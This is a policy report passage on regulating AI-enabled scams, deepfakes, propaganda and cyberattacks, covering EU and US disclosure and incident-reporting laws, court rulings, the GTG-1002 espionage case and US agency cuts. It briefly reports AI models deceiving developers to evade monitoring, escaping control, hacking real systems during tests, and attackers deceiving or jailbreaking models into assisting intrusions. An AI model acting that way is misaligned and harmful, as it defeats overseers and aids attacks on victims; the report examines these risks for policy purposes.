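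The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), dated 3 December, concerns advertisements in which scammers used AI to impersonate public figures. The Commission thinks Meta didn't do enough to assess this tactic or to detect fake accounts that posted large numbers of these advertisements. It suggests verifying advertisers' identities. The case is about fraud, but verification would also make it harder for propagandists to buy advertisements under a false name. Meta can still respond, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

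The EU's AI Act puts duties on AI companies and on those who use their tools. Companies have to add machine-readable marks to the material their systems generate, and people who use AI professionally have to disclose deepfakes. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a law firm, sets out the dates after the 2026 amendment:

| Duty | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
| Marking by AI systems new to the market | 2 August 2026 |
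| Marking by generative systems already on the market | 2 December 2026 |
| Disclosure of deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |

Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* reports that the amendment did not extend the deadline for disclosing deepfakes. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL.

The Act has a large exception for written material. Publishers normally have to disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, but not if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. This is reasonable for a newspaper whose reporters use AI to tidy their drafts, but an invented news site can also claim the exception, at least until a regulator asks it to identify its editor.

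### Disclosure rules for political advertisements

Since 10 October 2025, political advertisements in the EU have had to carry a label that names the sponsor and the election and says where to find details such as the price and any targeting. Advertisers need people's explicit consent to target them with personal data, and can't profile people using data that reveals their politics or religion. In the three months before a vote, sponsors from outside the EU can't buy political advertisements. These rules apply whether or not anyone used AI.

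Google and Meta decided to stop carrying political advertisements in the EU rather than meet its requirements for them. Google pointed to legal uncertainty, and Meta called the requirements unworkable. Their withdrawal removed an easy way for foreign propagandists with money to reach people, but it also removed a cheap way for new parties and charities to do so. Established politicians could still reach their existing followers.

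Rules for paid advertisements do not cover unpaid posts. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, two members of parliament from Geert Wilders's party turned out to be running an anonymous Facebook page with AI-made pictures of Frans Timmermans, the leader of a rival party. One picture showed police arresting him. Wilders apologised. Because the posts were unpaid, a rule for paid advertisements would not have required the two members to disclose that they ran the page.

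In the United States, platforms such as Facebook and YouTube have disclosure rules for political advertisements, as *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* explains, and states have added more disclosure rules. Even so, most of the AI-made advertisements that the Wesleyan Media Project counted had no AI disclaimer. Not all of these broke a rule, since state laws differ and many cover only deceptive fakes of candidates.

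Campaigns have a reason to leave out AI disclaimers. In a 2024 experiment at New York University, Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues found that the disclaimers hurt the candidate who made the advertisement, even when the use of AI was harmless. That effect might discourage deepfakes if every campaign followed the rules, but if some don't, the disclaimers hurt only the candidates who comply.

### American laws on election deepfakes

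By June 2026, 31 US states had laws on election deepfakes. Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026) reports that 28 of them require disclosure, which often lets a fake keep circulating with a label. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit certain fakes even if they are labeled. Maryland's ban applies all year, while the other two apply only before elections, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026).

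Courts have now considered several of these laws:

| Law | What it required | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California AB 2655 | Large platforms had to remove or block deceptive fakes of candidates | A judge struck it down in August 2025; the state appealed |
| California AB 2839 | Banned many deceptive election fakes and let anyone who received one sue | The same judge struck it down in August 2025 |
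| Hawaii Act 191 | Banned deceptive election media without a prescribed disclaimer | A judge blocked it permanently in January 2026 |
| Minnesota's ban | Bans certain fakes in the 90 days before an election | Still in force |
| Montana SB 25 | Restricts AI advertisements that misrepresent a candidate's position | A judge blocked it in September 2026, but only for the people who sued |

MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* explains that AB 2655 failed because of Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The other rulings against the states were about free speech. A law that restricts political speech because of its content must serve a compelling public interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. The judges in California, Hawaii and Montana accepted that protecting elections is such an interest,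 but ruled that the laws restricted more speech than necessary.

The Hawaii case has the fullest account of both sides. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, and Dawn O'Brien, a resident, challenged the law. O'Brien wanted to post an AI-made picture of Donald Trump endorsing Hawaii's Democratic governor without a disclaimer, which had to be at least as large as any other text in the picture. In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii quoted the California judge's view that such a disclaimer "would kill the joke".

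The state's expert argued that deepfakes are realistic and memorable, and spread too quickly for corrections to work. The challengers' expert replied that written falsehoods also spread quickly, and that notes from other users reduce the sharing of misinformation. The judge sided with the challengers. She considered corrections and public education viable alternatives, and said the state had not shown that its existing laws, such as those on defamation, were inadequate.

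The research on notes supports the state's point about speed, since most sharing happens before a note appears. But the state had to prove that milder measures wouldn't work, and its law was very broad. It covered anything made with "digital technology", a term it didn't define, and the state's lawyer conceded that it could apply to a private message that only one person saw.

The California judge objected that AB 2839 punished fakes that could harm a candidate but not those that flattered one (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025)). A law like this can apply to fairly crude political attacks. In Montana, three candidates complained to the state after a campaign group added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates on its flyers (*AI Challenge Watch's Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*).

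Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes is still in force, partly because a state legislator waited 16 months before asking a court to suspend it. An appeals court refused the request because of that delay, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The court has not decided whether the ban violates free speech.

Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, argue that lawmakers shouldn't build content laws around AI. A narrow definition of AI would let liars switch to a tool it doesn't cover, while a broad one would cover ordinary photo editing. They add that election officials now worry more about fake evidence than about fake candidate advertisements. In California's June 2026 primary, for example, someone used AI to alter real footage of ballot counting to support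 claims of fraud.

Even a law against specific falsehoods can be hard to defend in court. In August, the Eighth Circuit (2026), the appeals court that covers Minnesota, sided with a group that wanted to say certain felons can't vote. State law lets felons vote unless they are in prison, but the group believes the state constitution doesn't allow this. A law against giving the wrong polling date is easier to defend, because the date isn't a matter of opinion.

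All these laws work best against people a court can find. Texas bans some deepfakes in the last 30 days before an election, but that didn't stop the Russian video about Talarico. The fakes of him that Republicans published openly in March and September came too early for the ban. Candidates can sue for defamation at any time, but a judgment is unlikely to arrive before the vote. *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) reports that some candidates had turned to lawyers by October.

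### South Korea's ban

South Korea has a much stricter rule. Since January 2024, its election law has prohibited campaign deepfakes that are hard to distinguish from reality, even labeled ones, during the 90 days before a vote. Campaigns can use labeled deepfakes before that period. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison.

The National Election Commission looks for violations and asks platforms to delete them. It dealt with 388 cases in the 2024 parliamentary election and more than 10,000 in the 2025 presidential election. The increase may reflect better searching as well as more deepfakes, and the counts don't measure how many voters saw a fake before it was removed. The rule is easy to apply because officials don't have to decide whether a video is misleading. For the same reason, it prohibits even a realistic AI video that a candidate makes of herself, a restriction that an American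 court would be very unlikely to accept.

### When AI text looks ordinary

Even a perfect system for labelling AI content would leave much of the known propaganda intact:

| Case | What an AI label would reveal | What it would leave hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LKM Company's news sites | AI wrote the articles | One agency ran about 70 "independent" sites |
| The Iranian operation's articles | AI polished the English | The journalists didn't exist |
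| Comic strips about data centres | AI drew the pictures | The "Americans" posting them were probably in China |
| Republican advertisements with a fake Talarico | AI made the candidate's speech | Nothing about the sponsor, who was named |

A "made with AI" label addresses the main deception only in the Republican advertisements. In the other cases, readers needed to know who was behind the material. Many honest writers also use AI to polish their English or draw a cartoon, and as more of them do, the label will become less useful for judging whether to trust a post.

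Platforms could ask everyone who posts about politics to prove their identity, but that would endanger people like the Chinese dissidents whom the police are trying to find and silence. Checking only advertisers is safer, because people who pay to reach strangers give up less by identifying themselves, and most dissidents don't need to advertise. These checks would still miss fake accounts that post for free, which platforms have to find from their behaviour.

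## What must be reported to the authorities, and when?

An organisation that is hacked may have to tell its government within a day. If the hackers used an AI model, its developer will rarely have to tell anyone, because American laws on AI incidents cover few incidents less serious than a disaster. The EU's rules for AI developers may cover more.

Reporting duties come from two separate sets of laws. Cybersecurity laws require the victim to report an intrusion, whether or not the attacker used AI. Newer AI laws require developers to report certain incidents involving their models, even if no one broke into a computer system. A single attack could trigger both duties, one of them or neither.

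### What victims have to report

The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive, covers most medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health, chemicals and public administration. They must send the national authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. An incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people. An intrusion in which spies quietly copy mailboxes may not clearly meet that test. Member states had to write the directive into national law by October 2024, but 23 of the 27 had not fully done so in time.

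The United States passed a similar law in 2022, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), but its reporting duties will not take effect until CISA issues detailed rules. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, explains that covered organisations would have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA proposed the rules in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 legal deadline to finish them. The final version went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November.

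Under the proposed rules, a substantial loss of confidentiality would count as an incident, so a large theft of data would have to be reported even if nothing stopped working. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, so a power company that finds ARTEX's agents in its network can choose whether to report them.

Tech Jacks Solutions mentions two other laws that partly fill the gap. The EU's data protection law gives organisations 72 hours to report a breach of personal data, and US financial regulators give listed companies four business days to disclose an incident that matters to investors.

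American companies can also share information about threats voluntarily, and a 2015 law protects them from being sued for it. According to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*, the law expired on 1 October 2025 and Congress took six weeks to revive it. The latest extension runs only until 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Three dozen business groups have asked Congress to renew it for ten years, and Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that they cited AI attacks to argue for urgency.

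### What AI developers have to report

California was the first state to require reports from the developers of the most advanced AI models, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

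In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements another way.

| Rules | Apply from | First report due | Recipient |
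| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Within 15 days of discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
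| EU code of practice | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office |

The Illinois deadline comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in its engrossed form, the text before final passage.

A short deadline matters only if the incident is one the developer has to report. The three states use almost identical definitions of a "critical safety incident". It has to be one of the following:

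1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
4. Outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, the model deceives its developer to get round monitoring or controls, in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe.

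The definition of a catastrophic risk is also narrow. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by escaping the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

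### Does misuse by an outsider count?

In the three states, ordinary misuse falls outside the definition. If a criminal uses a chatbot to break into a company, the developer has to report it only if the damage is catastrophic and the AI worked without meaningful human supervision. The damage threshold is high, but a cyberattack can reach it. The White House estimated that NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack in 2017, caused $10 billion in damage, though it would not have met the supervision condition because people directed it.

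The laws' supervision requirement doesn't specify whose supervision counts, so an attacker who approves each important step may be providing "meaningful human oversight". If a court read the words that way, an attack could cause $2 billion in damage and still not be reportable, because the attacker had supervised the AI.

The laws also leave a gap for attacks on hospitals. All three set a 24-hour reporting deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only if they already count as critical safety incidents. The 2025 attacks in which an extortionist used Claude against healthcare providers and emergency services probably would not have triggered that deadline.

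The laws also apply only to "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it, so many attacks that use open-weight models would go unreported even if they caused enormous damage.

Lawmakers considered broader definitions. An earlier version of the New York State Senate's RAISE Act included "unauthorized use of a frontier model" if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That might have covered hackers who lied to Claude or used stolen access keys. The Senate's *S. 8828* replaced this version with California's definition. California had also narrowed its own bill, with amendments that limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. This excludes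 near misses of those kinds.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The definition has no billion-dollar threshold, and "indirectly" could include harm that a customer causes with the model.

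The EU code's reporting deadline depends on the type of harm. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that developers must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

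### The GTG-1002 case under each law

The GTG-1002 espionage campaign is a useful test case because its main dates are public. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and published its account on 13 November. Anthropic didn't give the exact day of detection, so this example assumes 15 September, 59 days before publication.

The victims' deadlines start when they learn of the intrusion. Anthropic notified affected organisations during a ten-day investigation but didn't say when each one heard. Suppose it told a victim on 22 September:

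| Rules | Who would report | First report due | In force at the time? | Would the case count? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIS2 | A victim in a covered EU sector | 23 September, with more detail by 25 September | Yes, in countries that had adopted it | Only if the intrusion was significant |
| CIRCIA | A victim in US critical infrastructure | 25 September | No | Probably, if the theft was substantial |
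| SB 53 | Anthropic | 30 September | No | No |
| RAISE Act | Anthropic | 18 September | No | No |
| SB 315 | Anthropic | 18 September | No | No |
| EU code | Anthropic | 20 September, if it was a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, but not yet enforceable | Arguable |

The two 72-hour deadlines are counted from the first day, on the assumption that Anthropic recognised then what had happened. If it reached a reasonable belief only at the end of its investigation, on about 25 September, it would have had until 28 September.

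California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), so the law came too late for this case. But Anthropic wouldn't have to report the same campaign to California even if it happened today. The hackers got into only a handful of organisations, nobody has reported deaths or damage near $1 billion, and people approved the main steps. Although the hackers deceived Claude, the clause about deception doesn't apply either, because Claude didn't deceive Anthropic to escape its controls.

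The answer under the EU code depends on facts that Anthropic hasn't published, including whether any victims were in the EU and what personal data the hackers took. Even with those facts, lawyers could argue about whether the code's definition of a cybersecurity breach covers a break-in at a customer's target or only one at the developer. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance with the Act, and Anthropic didn't specify which version of Claude the hackers used.

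Anthropic notified authorities anyway, apparently within those ten days and so before a 15-day deadline would have passed. It was also up to Anthropic whether to warn the victims promptly. The state laws would not have changed that, because none of them requires a developer to warn people whose systems were attacked with its model's help.

### Influence operations

None of these laws requires an AI developer to report an influence operation as such. LKM Company's network of fake news sites caused no deaths and involved no computer break-ins, so Anthropic could have closed the accounts without telling anyone. The EU code comes closest to requiring this, because it lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers have to manage. But developers would have to report an operation only if it led to one of the Act's serious harms.

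The EU's Digital Services Act covers large platforms but doesn't require them to notify a government about each influence network they remove. In the United States, people who do political work for a foreign government generally have to register with the Justice Department, but someone posing as an American on X is unlikely to register.

A duty to report propaganda, unlike a duty to report hacking, would send the government a stream of reports about political speech, including mistaken ones about its own critics. Some governments would be the wrong recipients because they run or commission propaganda campaigns themselves.

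### The cryptography disclosure

These laws don't clearly cover what Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed on 5 December 2026. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and told the US government before they told the public.

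The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned.

*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) gives some outside support. British officials briefed by the US government confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards.

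No attack had taken place, so there were no victims to report one, and a discovery that has harmed nobody isn't a critical safety incident. The closest requirement in SB 53 is that large developers send California's emergency office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Even if this discovery belonged in such a summary, a quarterly report to that office would be a poor way to warn people about weak cryptography.

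Telling a government first makes sense, because publishing the methods would help attackers before anyone could replace the algorithms. But it also gives that government an advantage. The NSA spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, and organisations everywhere use the same cryptography. The Americans told Britain, but the companies alone decided whom to tell first, and another developer might choose differently.

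### The case for wider reporting

The best reason to require more reports is that they can help protect other organisations from the same attack. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official quoted by Mascellino, said that "one organization's detection is another's protection". An attacker using AI agents may try the same weakness on hundreds of organisations in a day, so a warning that arrives within 72 hours will be too late for some of them but will still help others.

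Early reports also preserve evidence. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that signs of an approaching incident are often scattered and quickly overwritten, so the European Commission wants developers to keep records before anything goes wrong. The Commission has also said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which matters because a company that expects a fine for reporting will look for reasons to decide that nothing reportable happened.

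Mandatory reporting would also improve counts of AI-assisted attacks, because the counts would depend less on which cases companies choose to publicise. They would still miss intrusions that victims don't notice.

CISA's proposed rules could impose a heavy burden. They would affect an estimated 316,244 organisations, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. If one in 20 had a reportable incident each year, CISA would receive about 15,800 reports, or 43 a day. Many commenters asked CISA to cover fewer organisations and require less. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, think that meetings CISA held in June may offer clues to how it will respond.

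Victims may also have to report the same attack several times. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how an electricity or water company can be required to report to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. The people writing these reports may also be the ones trying to remove the intruder.

If AI developers had to report all misuse, officials could easily overlook another case like GTG-1002 among the reports. Reporting each of the 832 banned accounts in Anthropic's year-long study would have produced more than two reports a day from a single company, many about people who had harmed nobody.

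A more sensible threshold would be evidence that someone used a model to break into a real organisation's systems. That would have covered GTG-1002 and the 2025 extortionist, but not a teenager who asked for malware and got a refusal.

Confidentiality makes people more willing to report but limits what everyone else learns. California exempts developers' reports from its public records law because releasing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The public will get anonymized yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. These may contain very little because few incidents qualify. CISA can also keep victims' voluntary submissions confidential.

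A central collection of reports would be worth stealing, because it might describe weaknesses that victims had not yet fixed. The FBI and other agencies disclosed breaches in autumn 2026, so victims have reason to ask how well a government would protect their reports.

### A common format

Reports are much more useful if they describe the same things in the same way. MITRE's catalogue of attack methods already gives cybersecurity a shared vocabulary. CISA's revised reporting form, announced on 9 November 2026, uses the catalogue's terms, and Anthropic used them to classify the accounts it banned. In principle, an analyst could therefore compare what attackers asked an AI model to do with what victims found in their networks.

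The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and has published a common framework for reporting them. The European Commission (2025) has said it wants its own rules to match that framework where possible. DISARM is an open catalogue for influence operations, modelled on MITRE's, and its use is voluntary.

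Governments could also accept each other's reports. California and New York can let developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's, if one is created. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single website where organisations could meet several EU reporting duties at once. The US national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told Federal News Network that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the new CIRCIA rules to existing ones (*White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026).

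A standard form may leave out three details that a shared database would need: what the AI did, how strong the evidence for that is, and how the victim found out about the attack. Analysts need the third detail because they can estimate how many attacks went unnoticed only if developers and victims detect attacks independently. When a developer warns a victim, it could include a reference number for the victim to copy into the official report. Analysts would then know that both reports describe the same attack and that only the developer discovered it.

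## Which public bodies can act, and are they equipped to?

US agencies can still investigate AI-assisted intrusions and help the victims. They are less well equipped to warn voters about foreign propaganda because, before the 2026 midterms, the federal government closed or cut back the main units that did this.

No single body can deal with a whole attack or campaign:

| Body | What it can do | Main limit |
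| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber agencies, such as CISA | Warn of attacks, help victims, order federal civilian agencies to fix flaws | Can mostly only advise companies and states |
| Police and intelligence services | Identify attackers, seize web addresses, arrest suspects | Many suspects live abroad, and much of the evidence is secret |
| Election officials | Correct false claims about voting | Often can't tell who made a fake |
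| Regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Demand documents and testimony from companies | Can do little about anonymous foreign attackers |
| Testing institutes, such as Britain's AISI | Measure what a model can do | Can't prohibit its release |
| Legislatures | Demand evidence and change the law | Slow, and the majority chooses what to investigate |

Law enforcement agencies can do some things that companies can't. In July 2024 the US Justice Department seized two web addresses that a Russian network had used to register email accounts for invented personas, many of them American. The network had created the personas with AI software. The department also searched 968 of the network's X accounts. X could suspend those accounts itself, but seizing the addresses took a court order.

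Testing institutes can identify a danger without being able to remove it. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, AISI's American counterpart, found that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards. The figure for American models was 8%. A year later, ARTEX users chose DeepSeek's models more often than any others.

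### What the United States cut

| Unit | Its work | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force | Investigated covert foreign campaigns and shared leads with platforms | The Attorney General disbanded it in February 2025 |
| CISA's election security work | Helped election offices protect their systems and answer false claims about voting | In early 2025 CISA put staff on leave and stopped funding a centre where election offices shared warnings |
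| The State Department's office on foreign information manipulation | Exposed foreign propaganda abroad | The Secretary of State closed it in April 2025 |
| The Foreign Malign Influence Center | Brought together intelligence on foreign influence | In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence announced that other offices would absorb its core work |

CISA also lost about a third of its staff during 2025. In June 2026 the president ordered it to extend its tools and services to states, local authorities and critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. By November, Greig reported, the agency was also dealing with the wave of AI-assisted attacks.

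States had already begun to lose confidence in CISA. In June 2025 hackers replaced candidates' photographs on an Arizona election website with pictures of Ayatollah Khomeini, the founder of Iran's Islamic Republic. The office of Adrian Fontes, Arizona's Democratic secretary of state, didn't ask CISA for help because it no longer trusted the agency.

Three weeks before the midterms, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that federal cooperation with states and companies had weakened. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center had said the same in August. Neither account shows that an attack succeeded because of the weaker cooperation.

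In October 2024 the Russian influence operation Storm-1516 released a fake video of someone destroying ballots marked for Donald Trump in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. County officials called it fake within hours, and the next day the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence publicly blamed Russia. When the group released a fake video accusing James Talarico of sexual assault two years later, the public attribution came instead from a private company and a university researcher.

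The comparison is imperfect because election officials know what their own ballots look like but not what happened in a classroom years ago. Even so, a federal agency could have said the account was probably Russian. The government was evidently still collecting intelligence, since members of Congress described a classified report on Russian activity that October. The cuts seem to have damaged the government's ability to tell people what it knew more than its ability to collect intelligence.

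### The censorship argument

The administration gave several reasons for the cuts. Attorney General Pam Bondi wanted to free staff for more urgent work and prevent political abuse of prosecutions. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said his department's office had spent millions of dollars silencing Americans. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, called the Foreign Malign Influence Center redundant and said the previous administration had used it to justify suppressing free speech.

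These complaints had a real basis. During the 2020 election, CISA forwarded social media companies the reports of false posts it received from officials. The companies made the final decision about what to do with the posts, but a government request can feel like an order to a company the government regulates.

In October 2020, 51 former intelligence officials wrote that emails attributed to Joe Biden's son Hunter had the marks of a Russian operation, while admitting that they had no evidence of Russian involvement. The laptop the emails came from was genuine. The letter wasn't an agency's finding, but it showed how talk of foreign interference can help a candidate dismiss an embarrassing story.

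In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed *Murthy v. Missouri*, a case about federal pressure on platforms, because the people suing hadn't shown that the government caused the restrictions on their posts. The Court therefore did not rule on whether the pressure was legal.

The censorship concern is a good reason to restrict what officials may ask platforms to remove, but not a reason for CISA to stop paying for election offices to warn each other about hackers, since those warnings have little to do with anyone's speech. An agency can also publish evidence that Russians run an account without asking a platform to delete it.

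### France's alternative

France created Viginum in July 2021 to expose foreign interference online. The agency belongs to the prime minister's defence and security secretariat and works from publicly available material. It can't remove posts. A campaign falls within its remit only if it meets four conditions:

1. It threatens France's fundamental interests.
2. Its content is clearly inaccurate or misleading.
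3. Its operators spread the content artificially or automatically, on a large scale and on purpose.
4. A foreign state or other foreign group is directly or indirectly involved.

These conditions keep most ordinary political argument out of Viginum's reach. They also exclude purely domestic deception, such as a French party running fake accounts.

In June 2023 Viginum exposed a Russian campaign that had copied the websites of French newspapers and the foreign ministry. The EU imposed sanctions on seven people and five organisations the next month. In May 2025 Viginum published an analysis of 77 operations that it attributed to Storm-1516. Journalists and researchers in other countries can use reports like this to compare a new video with the group's known methods.

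Exposure hasn't stopped the operators. A year after Viginum described the Pravda network, the network was publishing millions of articles a year, and Storm-1516 went on to attack Talarico. Nobody has shown that Viginum's reports made French voters harder to deceive. Viginum's clearest achievement is a public record that other people can check. In the United States, such records now come mostly from companies and universities.

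Viginum reports to the prime minister, so a government could encourage the agency to publish findings that hurt political opponents and to delay findings that hurt the government. A committee on ethics and science supervises the agency, but it can't easily judge investigations the agency never opened.

### The order and accord of 29 September 2026

On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order on AI and a separate accord with the leaders of six companies. Neither gave any agency new powers over AI companies.

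The order, summarised in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), made agencies call AI "super intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the legal definition stays the same and that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress, which could change which systems a law covers.

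The accord's formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes its central principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out its four layers:

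1. The company monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outsider assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

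The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord acknowledges that lawmakers may eventually make the measures law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it.

Opinions differed on whether the accord was enough. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the step towards self-regulation but thought it left questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability,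 regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

The accord followed several incidents in which AI models broke into real systems during tests, and its wording about hacking reflects that. It would do less about most of the attacks described here, because DeepSeek and the developers of ARTEX and Cairn didn't sign it. It also names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as risks, but not propaganda. Its most useful provision for catching misuse is the outside assessment, because an assessor could test whether Anthropic's monitoring would catch another group like GTG-1002.

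### The June order on cybersecurity

An earlier executive order, signed on 2 June 2026, made it US policy to work with companies to "harden" government and private systems against attack, and set 30-day deadlines for agencies to prioritise the defence of military and national security systems (Federal Register, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) reports that the order also told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Such break-ins were already illegal, so the order changed prosecutors' priorities without creating new crimes.

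The order also called for agencies to design a voluntary system for examining advanced models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the government asked for one month of early access, after industry complaints led it to drop a 90-day version. A month could give defenders time to fix flaws that a new model finds, but only if the developer takes part.

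According to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), the White House decided to keep the details of this system between the government and participating companies, so the public can't assess it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies are unhappy with the secrecy. There is a case for hiding test questions, since developers could train their models to pass them, but the government could still disclose who runs the tests and what happens when a model does badly.

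### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC can investigate AI companies without a new AI law, because it already has authority to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, in an inquiry that began that summer. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

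Investigators could use these powers to obtain records that outsiders have never seen. If a company told customers that it reliably blocked criminals and its own records showed otherwise, the FTC might have a deception case. But a subpoena isn't a finding of wrongdoing, and much of what companies hand over may remain confidential.

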